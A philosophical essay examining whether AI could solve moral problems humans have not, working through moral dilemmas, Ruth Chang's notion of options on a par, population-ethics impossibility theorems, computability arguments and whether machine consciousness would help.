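# Can AI Solve Moral Problems That Humans Cannot? The Argument That Moral Competence Needs a Concept of Humanity

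## What it means to solve a moral problem, and the argument that machines cannot

Philosophers disagree about whether AI could solve moral problems that humans have not solved. Some think it could not, even if it had a conscious mind like ours, because answering a moral question requires understanding what it is to be a human being. Others expect AI to improve moral thinking a good deal by supplying facts, correcting bias, or reasoning further than people can.

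Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, imagines a man called Adam whose father, Zack, is on life support in a coma after a car accident. Adam must decide what the doctors should do, because Zack left no instructions and Adam is his only child. If he tells them to stop, Zack will most likely die, and his organs could save three other people. If they do everything they can, Zack will most likely live for another ten years with a reduced quality of life. Adam loves his father. Zack is a moral philosopher who has argued for much of his career that people should always do what is best for the greatest number, but in practice he has often put his own family first.

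Adam then installs a phone app trained on ethics journals and interviews with professional ethicists. Given the details of a case, it very accurately reproduces the advice that a panel of experts would give. Adam follows the advice and sleeps well that night. Sparrow tells the story to make Adam look foolish, but it also raises the question of what Adam lacked that a machine could have given him. The answer depends on why he was stuck.

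### Why a moral problem stays unsolved

A moral problem is a question about what someone ought to do, or about what is right or good, that the known facts do not settle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* counts a problem as ethical only if it is unclear what is ethical, which excludes clearly wrong acts such as fraud and murder. Adam's case meets this standard, but he could be stuck for any of four reasons, and each calls for a different kind of help.

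He may not know how well Zack would live if he survived, or whether Zack's organs would save three people. Sparrow grants that when people ask for moral advice, much of what they want is answers to questions like these. A missing fact is the whole problem when the people concerned already agree on what matters, and so would agree on what to do once they learned the fact. Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, give the example of someone who wants to recycle an empty cup but does not know what it is made of or whether waste from the nearest bin reaches an efficient recycling plant. That person's values are not in doubt. Some facts cannot be found out, and what Zack would have wanted for himself may be one of them.

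Or Adam may have the facts but reason badly from them. Giubilini and Savulescu cite evidence that people who fear an outcome judge it more probable than it is, so a son who dreads his father's death may not take in the prognosis the doctors gave him. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021), in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, list ignorance, confusion and bias among the most common sources of error in moral judgement. The same errors can affect public policy. Outbreaks of bubonic plague in Zaire and India in the 1990s led to military quarantines, but nobody enforced similar measures against HIV, tuberculosis or malaria, although those diseases had higher rates of illness and death. Giubilini and Savulescu attribute this to sudden outbreaks capturing people's attention in a way that slow, familiar diseases do not.

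A correction solves a problem of this kind if the person who made the mistake would accept it on seeing it, because it appeals to principles that person already holds. Weakness of will is different, since someone who knows he ought to visit his father but stays at home has no unsolved problem. Giubilini and Savulescu discuss the two together because they want better conduct as well as better answers.

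Now suppose that the prognosis is clear and everyone is reasoning well. A utilitarian, for whom the right act is the one with the best results for everyone taken together, may still hold that three lives outweigh one. Someone else may reply that a son does not trade his father for strangers. Zack seems to have held the first view in his published work and the second in his private life. This is a disagreement about principles, and people disagree even about what would count as solving it. According to moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or feels, a solution is the true answer together with the reasons for it, even if the losing side never accepts it. Someone who rejects realism may ask instead for agreement, provided that the parties reach it through reasons each of them can accept. A vote or a coin toss would settle what happens to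 Zack, but it would not solve the disagreement by either standard. The advisor that Giubilini and Savulescu have in mind does not try to solve disagreements about principles. It takes its principles from the user, and its advice always amounts to "if these are your principles then you ought to do x".

The last possibility is that Adam faces a moral dilemma in the strict sense, a situation in which a person ought to do each of two things but cannot do both. Perhaps he ought to stand by his father and also ought to let the three strangers have their chance. Philosophers dispute whether such dilemmas exist. If Adam is in one, further thought will not reveal the right choice, because there is none. An answer could still succeed by showing that the conflict is real and does not come from ignorance or muddle, and by explaining what Adam would owe, and to whom, whichever way he chose. That would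 be worth more than a firm verdict. Harvard Kennedy School's *AI models appear to recognize moral complexity* reports that leading AI models, when they face hard trade-offs, produce statements about feeling conflicted and then choose decisively, but choosing decisively does not solve a trade-off that has no right answer.

It can be hard to tell which of the four applies. Two relatives who have argued about life support for years may disagree about a principle or about a fact that neither has checked, and the length of the argument is poor evidence of which it is.

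### Competence, agents and two senses of "humanity"

Moral competence is the ability to notice what matters morally in a situation, judge it well and give reasons for the judgement. To test for it in language models, AI systems that learn from very large amounts of text to produce text, researchers have had to divide it into parts. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) uses five: picking out the morally relevant features of a case, deciding how important each one is, explaining why it matters, combining the reasons into an overall judgement, and noticing when the case calls for more information. The fifth is easy to overlook, but an app that gave a verdict on Zack without asking whether he had ever talked about his wishes would have failed at it, even if the verdict was good.

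Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, give a similar list of four abilities, from identifying relevant facts to making a recommendation that fits how the reasons were weighed. They call these abilities "moral reasoning" and treat them as an essential part of moral competence, but not all of it. Their results on moral reasoning are encouraging. They had three leading models write out what a good analysis of a hard case should consider, and by an automated judge's count, the models covered 84 to 89 per cent of what human experts had written for the same cases.

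Many writers require more than acceptable answers before they call a system morally competent. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) distinguishes moral performance, which is producing acceptable answers, from moral competence, which is the capacity to produce them for morally appropriate reasons. Kilov and colleagues illustrate the point with arithmetic. A system that perfectly predicted how people answer mathematical questions would also reproduce their mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes a number smaller, so nobody would call it good at mathematics.

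*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a still stronger sense of moral competence, which applies only to agents capable of evaluation, motivation, responsibility and concern for others. Current language models do not have moral competence in this sense. The definition at the start of this discussion deliberately leaves out motivation and concern, because sceptics and optimists about machines disagree about whether good moral judgement requires them, and a definition should not settle that disagreement.

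A moral agent is a being that can act for moral reasons and that others can hold responsible for what it does. Adam is one. An artificial moral agent is a machine whose builders intend it to make moral decisions itself. According to Sparrow, the two most discussed examples are weapons that would judge whether the military gain from an attack justifies the casualties, and driverless cars when any manoeuvre will hurt someone. The label can mislead, because a machine might make such decisions without being responsible for anything, in which case it would not be a moral agent.

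An artificial moral advisor gives moral advice and leaves the decision to a person. Adam's app is one that imitates a panel of experts. The design that Giubilini and Savulescu describe could instead ask the user what she thinks appropriate in various circumstances, work out a set of rules from her answers, and then rank her options by how well each one complies.

Consciousness here means subjective experience: there is something it is like to be a conscious being. Adam has such experience as he stands in the hospital corridor, while most people assume his phone has none. Intelligence is different from consciousness, and a machine might in principle have a great deal of intelligence without having any experience.

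The remaining term, "humanity", has two senses that are easy to confuse. In the first, it refers to human life, and the concept of humanity is the understanding of what it is to be a human being, with a human body, life and death. Immanuel Kant, the eighteenth-century German philosopher, used the second sense when he told people never to treat humanity merely as a means. He was referring to the capacity to set ends and act on reasons. "Rational nature" is a clearer name for this capacity, which need not belong to only one species.

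Zack's case shows how the two senses of humanity differ. He is fully human in the first sense, because he has a human body, a past, a son and a death that may be close. But his power to set ends is at best dormant. A machine might be able to set ends and act on reasons without having a body that could fall ill or a father to lose. Sceptics who say that morality depends on a concept of humanity mean the first sense, human life.

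### The argument in five steps

The sceptical argument runs as follows. This is a reconstruction, which joins up claims that different philosophers defend separately.

1. Some moral problems have survived long reflection by people who were conscious and well informed.
2. Human-like consciousness would give a machine nothing that those people lacked.
3. Anyone who offers a solution to a moral problem, or judges one, must do so in concepts tied to being human.
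4. A machine either shares those concepts, and then inherits human disagreements, or lacks them, and then does not answer the human problem.
5. So a machine will not solve the moral problems that humans cannot.

The first step limits the argument to problems that remain after well-informed people have reflected for a long time. These people are supposed to have dealt with missing facts and hasty reasoning, so the remaining problems should be disagreements about principles, or dilemmas in the strict sense. The conclusion therefore doesn't rule out that a machine could help Adam with the prognosis, or point out that fear has distorted his estimate of the odds.

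Step 2 is meant to block the natural reply that a machine with feelings would do better. Many people infer this from their suspicion that present-day AI cannot grasp moral matters because it feels nothing. The sceptic answers that everyone who has ever failed to solve a moral problem was conscious too. Adam has all the experience one could want a machine to have, including the capacity to suffer at a bedside, and he still cannot solve his moral problem.

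The argument depends most on its third step, which is also the hardest to state. If Adam put his question to a friend, he might ask whether stopping treatment would be a betrayal, or whether he could live with himself afterwards. He learned to talk like this among people who are born, depend on one another and die. The sceptic holds that there is no neutral vocabulary into which Adam could translate the question without changing it. The same applies to judging answers. To recognise a proposal as a good answer, Adam has to see how it bears on betrayal and on what he could live with, and he cannot do this if the proposal is put in other terms.

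Step 4 then leaves two possibilities for the machine. In the first, it has learned to use "father" and "owe" as people do. But some people who use these words say that a son owes more to his father than to three strangers, while others deny it, and mastering the usage does not reveal who is right. In the second, the machine works with concepts of its own and computes which action yields the most of some quantity. Even if the calculation is flawless, it does not answer Adam's question, which was not about that quantity.

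Different writers support different steps of the argument. Kathinka Evers, who works on the philosophy of mind at Uppsala University, supplies material for steps 2 and 4. In *Artificial Consciousness*, she finds few if any values that all humans share, and she finds human sympathy so selective that she sees no reason to expect benevolence from a conscious machine that humans made. Sparrow defends a version of step 3, on which a moral decision belongs to a particular person and moral advice gets its weight from the life the adviser has led. He draws on writers influenced by Ludwig Wittgenstein, such as Peter Winch and Raimond Gaita, who connect the meaning of moral words with what Wittgenstein called a form of life, the shared activities and reactions within which words and rules have meaning.

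By contrast, Bostrom, in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, expects a superintelligence to answer moral questions more accurately than people do, to the extent that those questions have correct answers that reasoning and evidence can reach. He defines a superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. Julian Savulescu and Alberto Giubilini expect software to bring people closer to their own moral standards, which could happen even if step 5 is correct.

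## Moral problems that may have no solution

The sceptical argument starts from moral problems that conscious, well-informed people have not solved despite long reflection. The answers may be hard to find, in which case a better reasoner might find them, or there may be no answers. The second possibility supports the sceptic less than it seems to. If a problem has no solution, even an ideal human judge would fail to solve it, so a machine's failure would not be due to its lacking consciousness or a human life.

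### Dilemmas and the logic of "ought"

During the Second World War, a student of the French philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre had to choose between joining the Free French forces and staying home with his mother. He wanted to fight an enemy he thought evil and to avenge his brother, who had died in the German offensive of 1940. But he was his mother's only consolation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas*, Sartre saw him as torn between a personal devotion that was certain to do some good and a much larger cause in which he might achieve nothing.

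Some moral dilemmas remain even when the person choosing has all the relevant information. If the student had known that he would make a difference to the war, perhaps he ought to have gone. But in William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, Sophie knows the consequences of every option. A guard at a Nazi concentration camp tells her that she must choose which one of her two children will live, and that both will die if she refuses. She can't decide by ranking one principle above another either, because the same principle gives her the same reason to save each child.

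A conflict of duties is not enough for a dilemma in the strict sense. Someone who has borrowed a weapon from a friend should not return it while the friend is out of his mind, because the duty to prevent harm overrides the duty to give things back. In a genuine dilemma neither duty overrides the other. Kant, John Stuart Mill and W. D. Ross all assumed that an adequate moral theory would leave no room for such cases, and there is a logical argument on their side. Write O for "ought to" and C for "can":

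1. O(A). The student ought to join the Free French.
2. O(B). He ought to stay with his mother.
3. Not C(A and B). He cannot do both.
4. If O(A) and O(B), then O(A and B). Separate duties combine into a joint duty, a principle that philosophers call agglomeration.
5. If O(X), then C(X), whatever X is. "Ought" implies "can".

Lines 1, 2 and 4 together imply that the student has a duty to both go and stay. Line 5 then implies that he can do both, which contradicts line 3. At least one of the five lines must therefore be false, and people who deny that genuine dilemmas exist reject line 1 or line 2.

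The British philosopher Bernard Williams, in his 1965 essay "Ethical Consistency", gave up line 4 (agglomeration) instead. In his view, the student has a duty to go and a duty to stay, but no duty to do both, which is impossible. The same is true of other evaluative terms. For example, it can be sensible to accept a job in Leeds and sensible to accept one in Lyon, but not sensible to accept both. Other defenders of dilemmas have kept line 4 and rejected line 5.

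Ruth Barcan Marcus, an American logician, challenged the idea that a moral code which produces dilemmas must be inconsistent. In 1980 she proposed that a set of rules is consistent if, in some possible world, people can obey all of them in all circumstances. A defence lawyer, for example, must keep her client's secrets and be candid with the court. These duties conflict when a client lies under oath, but she can fulfil both in a world where clients never do, so the rules are consistent by Marcus's definition. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, this doesn't help a lawyer whose client has just lied. Marcus also thought that people should arrange their lives and institutions to reduce such conflicts. A machine that was good at foreseeing conflicts could help with that, even if it could not help once a conflict had arisen.

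Rejecting agglomeration, as Williams does, does not prevent a contradiction. If the student ought to stay, and staying rules out joining, then it seems that he ought not to join. But by line 1 he ought to join, so the same act is both obligatory and forbidden. To avoid the contradiction, a defender of dilemmas must either accept that an act can be both, which hardly anyone will, or deny that a duty to do something extends to whatever doing it necessarily brings about. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the principles that the defender would have to reject here have a better claim to be true by definition than agglomeration or "ought implies can". That seems right, so the best-known defence of dilemmas does not address the harder half of the problem.

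Opponents still have to explain the cases of the student and Sophie. They can say that one of the student's duties prevails even though he can't tell which. They usually say that Sophie has a single duty, to save one child or the other. Similarly, if a swimmer can reach only one of two drowning people, few would accuse her of wrongdoing, whichever she saves. Defenders of dilemmas find this less convincing for Sophie, because she has to pick out a child for the guard to kill, and that seems forbidden in a way that failing to reach a drowning person does not.

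Defenders of moral dilemmas also appeal to guilt. Nair (2015), in *Moral dilemmas*, sets out the argument that guilt is appropriate only if one ought to have done otherwise, and that in some hard cases guilt is appropriate whatever one does. Opponents such as McConnell, in *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency in Ethics* (1978), reply that this begs the question, because insisting that Sophie should feel guilt, and not just terrible regret, assumes that she has done wrong. An army medic who amputates a leg without enough anaesthetic will bitterly regret the pain she causes, but she has done nothing wrong. People can also feel guilty without having done wrong. A careful driver who kills a boy whose sled skids under the car will probably feel guilty, and most of us would think it odd if he simply announced that it wasn't his fault.

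So it remains open whether there are any genuine dilemmas. A computer could instantly check the derivation above, but the derivation only shows that five claims conflict. To choose which to reject, we have to decide what "ought" commits us to and when guilt is fitting, and people who understand the logic still disagree about those questions.

### Options on a par

The student's difficulty may also have an explanation that involves no contradiction. Perhaps neither option is better and both are permissible. One objection is that he would then be indifferent and could toss a coin, which seems wrong for a choice like his. Ruth Chang, a philosopher of law at Oxford, responds to this objection in *Hard Choices* (2017). Most people assume that if two things are comparable, the first is better, the second is better, or they are equally good. Chang argues for a fourth possibility, which she calls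 being on a par.

Her main argument uses an example about dessert. You taste a slice of apple pie and a bowl of lemon sorbet, and neither tastes better to you. To test whether they are equally good, you add enough whipped cream to the pie to make it definitely tastier than before. If the two desserts had been exactly equal, the improved pie would now be better than the sorbet, just as a gram added to one of two equal weights tips the scale. Yet you may well find that it still isn't better. In that case the original pie was neither better nor worse than the sorbet, nor equally good. Sartre's student seems to be in the same position. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, observes that if the student could contribute slightly more to the war than he had thought, he would still have no preference.

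Some philosophers conclude that such options cannot be compared. Chang disagrees, because a thimbleful of sorbet is plainly worse than a generous slice of pie, so sorbet and pie can be compared. On her account, when one option is better, the difference in value favours it, and when two are equally good, the difference is zero. Options on a par differ a good deal in value, but the difference favours neither.

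The most important objection for what a machine could do is that hard choices are hard only because we are ignorant. If one career is better than the other and we just can't see which, a superhuman reasoner could tell us. Chang replies that there is no hidden fact about which dessert tastes better to you, because you are the authority on that. She adds that, even about larger matters, people can be certain enough for practical purposes that neither option is better. Her reply is persuasive for desserts, but Adam, who is deciding whether to keep his father Zack on life support, doesn't have the same authority on whether loyalty to a father outweighs three strangers' lives. Wang reports that most philosophers who work on the topic think the student's difficulty lies in the values and not in his knowledge, though a minority disagree.

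Chang advises people facing a hard choice to commit to an option. She distinguishes the reasons the world gives us from those we create by putting ourselves behind something. When the given reasons are on a par, a person who commits to intellectual excitement gains a new reason to become a philosopher, and may then have most reason to do so. A person can also drift into an option without standing behind it, which is not irrational. Chang says many people end up in law school this way.

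This fits careers and marriages better than it fits moral problems, where other people suffer the consequences. Suppose Adam commits to family loyalty. The three strangers who need Zack's organs may ask why Adam's commitment should count against them. Chang can answer that commitments create decisive reasons only between options that were already on a par, so nobody can justify murder by committing to it, and the strangers can't complain that Adam chose the worse option. This answer is coherent, but it works only if the two options were on a par to begin with.

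If the student's options are on a par, he does no wrong whichever he chooses, but in a genuine dilemma he does wrong either way. The two situations might feel exactly alike to him.

### What a machine could do with a hard choice

Chang, in *Human in the Loop!*, complains that current technology makes no room for hard choices. Wang, who thinks she says too little about particular technologies, explains how this happens. The planning software in a driverless car typically scores each possible path on criteria such as safety, comfort and progress, multiplies each score by a weight that engineers have set, and adds up the results. One path's total must be higher than another's, or the two must be equal, so the software cannot represent any other relation between the paths.

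Engineers can instead have a program list the options that no other option beats on every count, a set called the Pareto front. This doesn't identify hard choices either. In Wang's example, someone must choose between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. Each option is better than the other in one respect, so both stay on the list, though nobody would find the choice hard.

As a remedy, Wang suggests giving a system several sets of weights, each a permissible way of balancing the values, and having it report a preference only when they all favour the same option. For example, one option might score 8 for loyalty and 3 for lives saved, and another 3 and 8. If loyalty has a weight of 0.6 and lives 0.4, the loyal option wins by 6 to 5. With the weights reversed, it loses by 5 to 6, so the system reports a hard choice. If the loyal option's loyalty score rises from 8 to 8.5, its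 totals become 6.3 and 5.2. The two weightings still favour different options, so the choice passes the small-improvement test. Wang presents this as a conceptual sketch and has not built it. Somebody would also have to make a moral judgement about which weightings are permissible. If the designers admit only one, the system will never report a hard choice, and if they admit nearly all of them, it will report almost every choice as hard.

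Language models differ because nobody builds them as a weighted sum over the options a user describes, and they can easily reply that a choice is hard. Wang objects that a model giving travel advice is predicting text, not weighing anything it cares about, and that no study has shown models distinguishing options that are on a par from options that are equal or merely uncertain. His point about the lack of evidence is fair. His claim that behaviour alone cannot reveal the distinction is less clear. Chang's readers learn that her desserts are on a par from what she writes about them, and researchers could present the same small improvements to a model and check whether its answers are consistent.

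Chang thinks that even a machine that reliably recognised hard choices could not settle them. *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, by Cheng, reports her argument from a talk in February 2025. A machine might predict what a person would commit to, but the new reason that commitment creates does not exist until the person commits. In an interview with Oxford's student newspaper (Cherwell, *Ruth Chang*, 2026), she compares leaving such choices to AI with letting well-meaning parents choose your career. They may not choose a bad one, but you become the version of yourself that they wanted. Goodman (2021) likewise holds that AI cannot and should not resolve some choices, and Laitinen and Sahlgren (2023) argue that robots lack the power to create reasons by committing.

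If Chang is right, extra intelligence doesn't help at this point because there is nothing left to discover. A machine that correctly told Adam that his options were on a par would have told him everything there is to know about how they compare. He would still have to choose, and whether anybody else could make the choice for him is a separate question.

Chang and her colleagues have begun to design systems along these lines. *The Parity Model*, from Oxford's Faculty of Law, describes a one-year project with simplified models. A recruitment system would flag a hard choice between candidates and ask the hiring committee what matters most to it. An app for personal decisions would draw out commitments the user might make. Neither approach suits every setting. Wang notes that a driverless car that handed each hard choice back to the driver would be useless, and probably dangerous.

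### Principles that cannot all be true

Sartre's student had to make a single choice, but general moral theories also face problems that may have no solution. In population ethics, which compares possible populations of different sizes, philosophers have proved that no general theory can satisfy all of a short list of conditions that almost everyone finds plausible. The British philosopher Derek Parfit discovered the basic difficulty. In the table, zero welfare means a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it.

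| Population | People and welfare | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 at 100 | 100,000 | 100 |
| A+ | 1,000 at 100 and 1,000 at 20 | 120,000 | 60 |
| B | 2,000 at 65 | 130,000 | 65 |

A+ is A with a thousand extra people whose lives are worth living, and everybody else is exactly as well off as before. This addition doesn't seem to make things worse, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* calls it reasonable to hold that A+ is better than A, or at least not worse. B has the same number of people as A+, but with higher total welfare, higher average welfare and perfect equality, so B seems better than A+. If it is, and A+ is at least as good as A, then B is better than A, even though the thousand original people each drop from a welfare of 100 to 65.

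If we start again with A and add 999,000 people at welfare 1, the average is about 1.1. We can then raise the newcomers and lower the original thousand until everybody is at 2. By the same reasoning, a million people whose lives are barely worth living are better than a thousand who flourish. Parfit named this the repugnant conclusion. His version, quoted in Arrhenius (2013), *Repugnant Conclusion*, holds that some much larger population with lives barely worth living would be better than a population of at least ten billion people who all have a very high quality of life.

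Other theories avoid the conclusion but have implications that are also hard to accept. If the average is what matters, then A is better than A+, because the newcomers lower the average from 100 to 60. But adding people in agony to a world where everyone else is in worse agony would then also be an improvement. Another proposal is to count a new life as a gain only above some critical level, say 40. A then scores 60,000, B scores 50,000 and A+ scores 40,000, so A ranks highest, as many people would like. But adding a thousand people at 20 now counts as a loss of 20,000, while adding a hundred people at minus 50 counts as a loss of only 9,000. It would therefore be better to create a hundred people whose lives are worse than nothing than a thousand whose lives are good.

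These troubles come from conflicts between principles, not from a lack of ingenuity. In *Repugnant conclusions*, Spears and Budolfson cite a 1989 proof by the economist Yew-Kwang Ng that any plausible ranking must imply the repugnant conclusion or violate one of two principles. The first is that adding worthwhile lives does not make things worse. The second is that, with the same people, an outcome that is more equal and has a higher total is better. The Swedish philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has since proved stronger results. In *One more axiological impossibility theorem* (2009), he shows that no theory can meet all five of the conditions he sets out. One requires, roughly, that a perfectly equal population is better than another of the same size if everyone in it is better off. Another forbids rankings like the one in the last paragraph, though only in extreme cases.

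Someone who accepts the repugnant conclusion might not be troubled by Ng's proof. Arrhenius's theorem is harder to dismiss, because it requires only that we avoid the worse "very repugnant conclusion". This says that a population of excellent lives is worse than one that combines people who suffer terribly with an enormous number whose lives are barely worth living. Arrhenius (2011) concludes in *The impossibility of a satisfactory population ethics* that such a theorem challenges "the very existence of a satisfactory population ethics".

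Parity may offer a partial escape. *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision* discusses a similar idea that Parfit proposed late in his career. When options can be on a par, "not worse than" is no longer transitive. Plain pie is not worse than sorbet, and sorbet is not worse than pie with cream, but plain pie is worse than pie with cream. So if A+ is merely not worse than A, a long series of small steps can end in a population that is worse than the one we started with, although no single step was a mistake. Parity helps less with the big leap. If the thousand flourishing people were better than the million people at 2, they would also be better than the mixed population, because the million are better than the mixed population. But we agreed that the thousand were not better than the mixed population. Parity therefore lets us deny that the million barely worthwhile lives are better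 than the thousand excellent ones, but unless we also drop a principle, we must still say that they are not worse.

Even a superintelligence could not satisfy all five of Arrhenius's conditions, because they contradict one another. It might, however, help us decide which condition to give up. Michael Huemer, in *In Defence of Repugnance*, argues that we should revise our intuition against the repugnant conclusion, because several biases may be responsible for it and the theories that avoid the conclusion have consequences that are even harder to accept. One possible bias is that people misjudge very large numbers, and whether they do is partly a factual question. In *Calibrating variable-value population ethics*, Spears and Stefánsson (2021) test theories on which extra lives matter less as the population grows. Given plausible estimates of how many people will ever live and how well, these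 theories lead to results that should seem repugnant to anyone who rejected the total view because of the repugnant conclusion. A machine could quickly do a lot of this work, which narrows the options, but choosing among the remaining unwelcome principles would still require moral judgement.

A broader suspicion, called moral indefinability, is that no ethical theory will ever give acceptable answers to all moral dilemmas while also being simple, precise and free of arbitrary exceptions. One reason is that our moral reactions evolved under several conflicting pressures to help people get along in small groups, so we should not expect principles drawn from them to give sensible answers about billions of people. For example, most of us think that killing children is terrible and that not having any is fine, yet many of us think human extinction would be terrible even if it happened because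 everybody stopped having children. Another reason is that moral concepts such as contentment and boredom may have no exact boundaries, just as nobody can say exactly where tables end and desks begin. If the suspicion is right, we may have to settle for a theory that leaves some important questions unanswered or answers them only vaguely.

Unlike Arrhenius's theorems, this is a conjecture. Human number sense presumably also evolved for small quantities, yet people developed mathematics that goes well beyond them. The conjecture will also seem more plausible to someone who thinks that moral claims resemble tastes than to a moral realist. Still, it weakens the common hope that the right answers are whatever we would believe after ideal reflection. A person can be idealised in many ways, and the idealised versions might disagree or conclude that ethics has no complete theory. A machine that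 reflected on our behalf could face the same disagreement or reach the same conclusion.

### Whether moral judgement is beyond computation

Some critics of machine ethics go further and argue that these difficulties put moral judgement out of reach of any computer. One version of the argument is that in a real dilemma, both obligations persist whatever the person does, and the matter is too serious for her to choose between them by rolling dice. Digital computers always deliver unambiguous results, the argument goes, so they cannot be a model of moral deliberation.

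An unambiguous result doesn't have to be an unambiguous recommendation. A program that looks for a whole number whose square is 2 can report that there is none. Similarly, a program could report that Sophie has a duty to each child, that she can't fulfil both, and that every option involves wrongdoing. It would derive a contradiction instead if its designers had included agglomeration and the other principles above. The critics are right about programs that always maximise expected utility, which will never report a dilemma because they rank conflicting options as tied at worst. But that limitation comes from the utilitarian theory their designers built in, and a human utilitarian would miss the dilemma too.

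Passamonti (2024), in *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, relies instead on a theorem about the halting problem, the question of whether a program will eventually stop or run for ever. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing proved that no single procedure can answer this question correctly for every program and every input. Passamonti imagines a military drone that has learned from examples to destroy military targets, minimise collateral damage and respect international law. It has locked on to an air base when civilians suddenly gather around the target. The drone must now reconsider, and if it never finishes doing so, it will carry out the strike by default. Passamonti asks whether a separate "Moral Checking Machine" could establish in advance that the drone will always reach a decision, and argues that Turing's theorem rules this out. He concludes that the drone is not a moral agent, because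 a moral agent must be able to decide in every situation.

Passamonti concedes that many of the drone's decisions may be perfectly computable, which undermines most of his conclusion. Turing's theorem rules out a single checker that works for all programs, but it doesn't rule out a proof that a particular program stops, and engineers can write programs for which that proof is easy. For example, they could program the drone to break off the attack if it hasn't reached a verdict within two seconds. A typical neural network also performs a fixed number of arithmetic steps for each output, so the calculation is certain to finish even if no human can interpret it. The drone can also make a decision that a checker couldn't foresee.

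Passamonti accepts that a human operator who simply stays on course has decided to do so. He might still deny that breaking off when time runs out is a decision, but it is hard to see why a pilot's standing order to turn back when in doubt should count for less when a program follows it. People also fail to meet his standard, since nobody can guarantee that a human officer will reach a decision in time in all circumstances.

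The theorem may limit people as much as machines. In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, Fox (2024) defends the physical Church-Turing thesis, which holds that a physical system can compute only what a Turing machine, the simple abstract computer in Turing's proof, can compute. No one has proved this, but contemporary physics supports it. If it is true and human brains are physical systems, then the limits that Turing found apply to brains too, and a machine could in principle compute any moral judgement that a brain reaches by computing. Fox also disputes the related claim that it is logically impossible to determine whether an arbitrary machine is moral. He finds that the theorem usually used to support such claims does not apply to every trait we might want a machine to have, so the impossibility does not follow in general.

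A more modest argument concerns how long a computation takes. Stenseke (2023) introduces it in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* with the example of a salad bar. If each ingredient had a fixed taste value, you could go down the line once and take the good ones. But ingredients affect one another, so to be sure of the best salad you have to consider every combination. With 30 ingredients there are 1,073,741,823 possible salads, and at one per second, imagining them all would take about 34 years. Each extra ingredient doubles the time. A government choosing among 30 health measures that affect one another has just as many combinations to consider, and lives depend on its choice.

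Stenseke examines problems drawn from theories based on consequences, duties and virtues, and finds that most are intractable, meaning that the time needed to solve them grows so fast as they get larger that no realistic computer could keep up. He concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible. This conclusion is much better supported than the argument from the halting problem, but it only rules out perfection. Finding a good salad takes far less than the 34 years needed to find the best one, and a machine that can compare a billion combinations may well choose better than a committee that can discuss twenty. Stenseke expects human morality to face similar limits, and suggests that they should affect what a moral theory can reasonably demand of anyone. These computational limits also have little bearing on Adam, who is choosing between two courses of treatment and would be just as stuck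 with unlimited time to calculate.

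## Whether human-like consciousness would help

If unlimited time to calculate would not help Adam, perhaps he needs something other than calculation. Some people hope that a conscious machine could provide it, but according to step 2 of the sceptical argument, it could not.

### The hope for a conscious machine

Evers described this hope in a talk in Paris in June 2025. People commonly believe that consciousness would let an artificial system make moral decisions intentionally, and that this would benefit humankind. They also believe that a machine can respect human values only if it is aware that some actions violate them. She suspects that vanity also plays a part, because whoever made a conscious being would resemble the god that people have long believed made them.

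Evers replies by pointing to humans, who are already conscious. Human sympathy is strong but selective. People help members of their own group but withhold that help from outsiders, and they rarely extend their concern to the whole species, let alone to every being that can feel. Understanding other people doesn't guarantee compassion either, since it often goes together with emotional distance. Evers thinks some of these tendencies may be innate, and she lists empathy alongside self-interest and xenophobia. High ideals don't remove the problem. The French revolutionaries who declared the rights of man in 1789 left out women, and Olympe de Gouges, who answered them with a declaration of the rights of woman, was executed in 1793.

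A machine built by humans would learn its values from data that people have produced, in which Evers finds no universal benevolence. Its makers couldn't easily filter out the bad values, because the people who hold them think they are good. A man who murders a woman for "honour", for example, is acting on a value. Pär Segerdahl, who summarised Evers's 2026 article for a research blog at Uppsala, points out that people already program drones and missiles to kill according to human values and norms. He asks whether giving machines human-like consciousness would also multiply our conflicts. Evers wonders whether we should hope that a conscious machine would not share human values.

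One of Evers's examples comes from Isaac Asimov's science fiction, in which robots obey a law against injuring human beings or letting them come to harm. In some of his later novels, the people of a planet called Solaria teach their robots that only someone with a Solarian accent is human. The robots can then kill anyone else without breaking the law. In *Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics Are Wrong*, Singer (2009) compares such robots to the perpetrators of real ethnic cleansing. The author is Peter W. Singer, who writes about war, and he published the piece in May 2009. Evers's slides date it to 2025 and credit it to "Peter Singer", so readers might mistake him for the well-known moral philosopher.

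Asimov's robots reason correctly from a bad definition of "human". The ability to feel horror at a stranger's death might not have made them doubt their accent test. People who carried out real genocides were capable of horror, but many of them regarded their victims as less than human, and their feelings did not correct that view.

However, the example shows more about moral conduct than about moral problems. We already know that a foreign accent doesn't make it acceptable to kill someone, so this isn't a question that long reflection has failed to settle. Evers is mainly asking whether a conscious machine would treat us well, while step 2 is about whether it would know better than we do what ought to be done. A cruel machine might know exactly what was right and ignore it, and kindness might not keep a machine from being as stuck as Adam over what to do.

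Her claim about universal values is more relevant. If people share few or no values, a machine can't adopt "human values", only the values of some people. It would then give Adam one side of a dispute he already knows about. That side could still be right, as could the other, because people can disagree about a question that has an answer.

### What follows if consciousness is not enough

The sceptic can validly draw one conclusion, that consciousness is not enough to solve moral problems. If it were, people would have solved all of them by now, because everyone who has tried was conscious. This argument doesn't depend on a gloomy view of human nature.

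A conscious machine might still do better than people, because it might differ from us in other ways that matter. Mathematicians failed to prove Fermat's last theorem for more than three hundred years before Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s. They were conscious, as he was, so they lacked something else.

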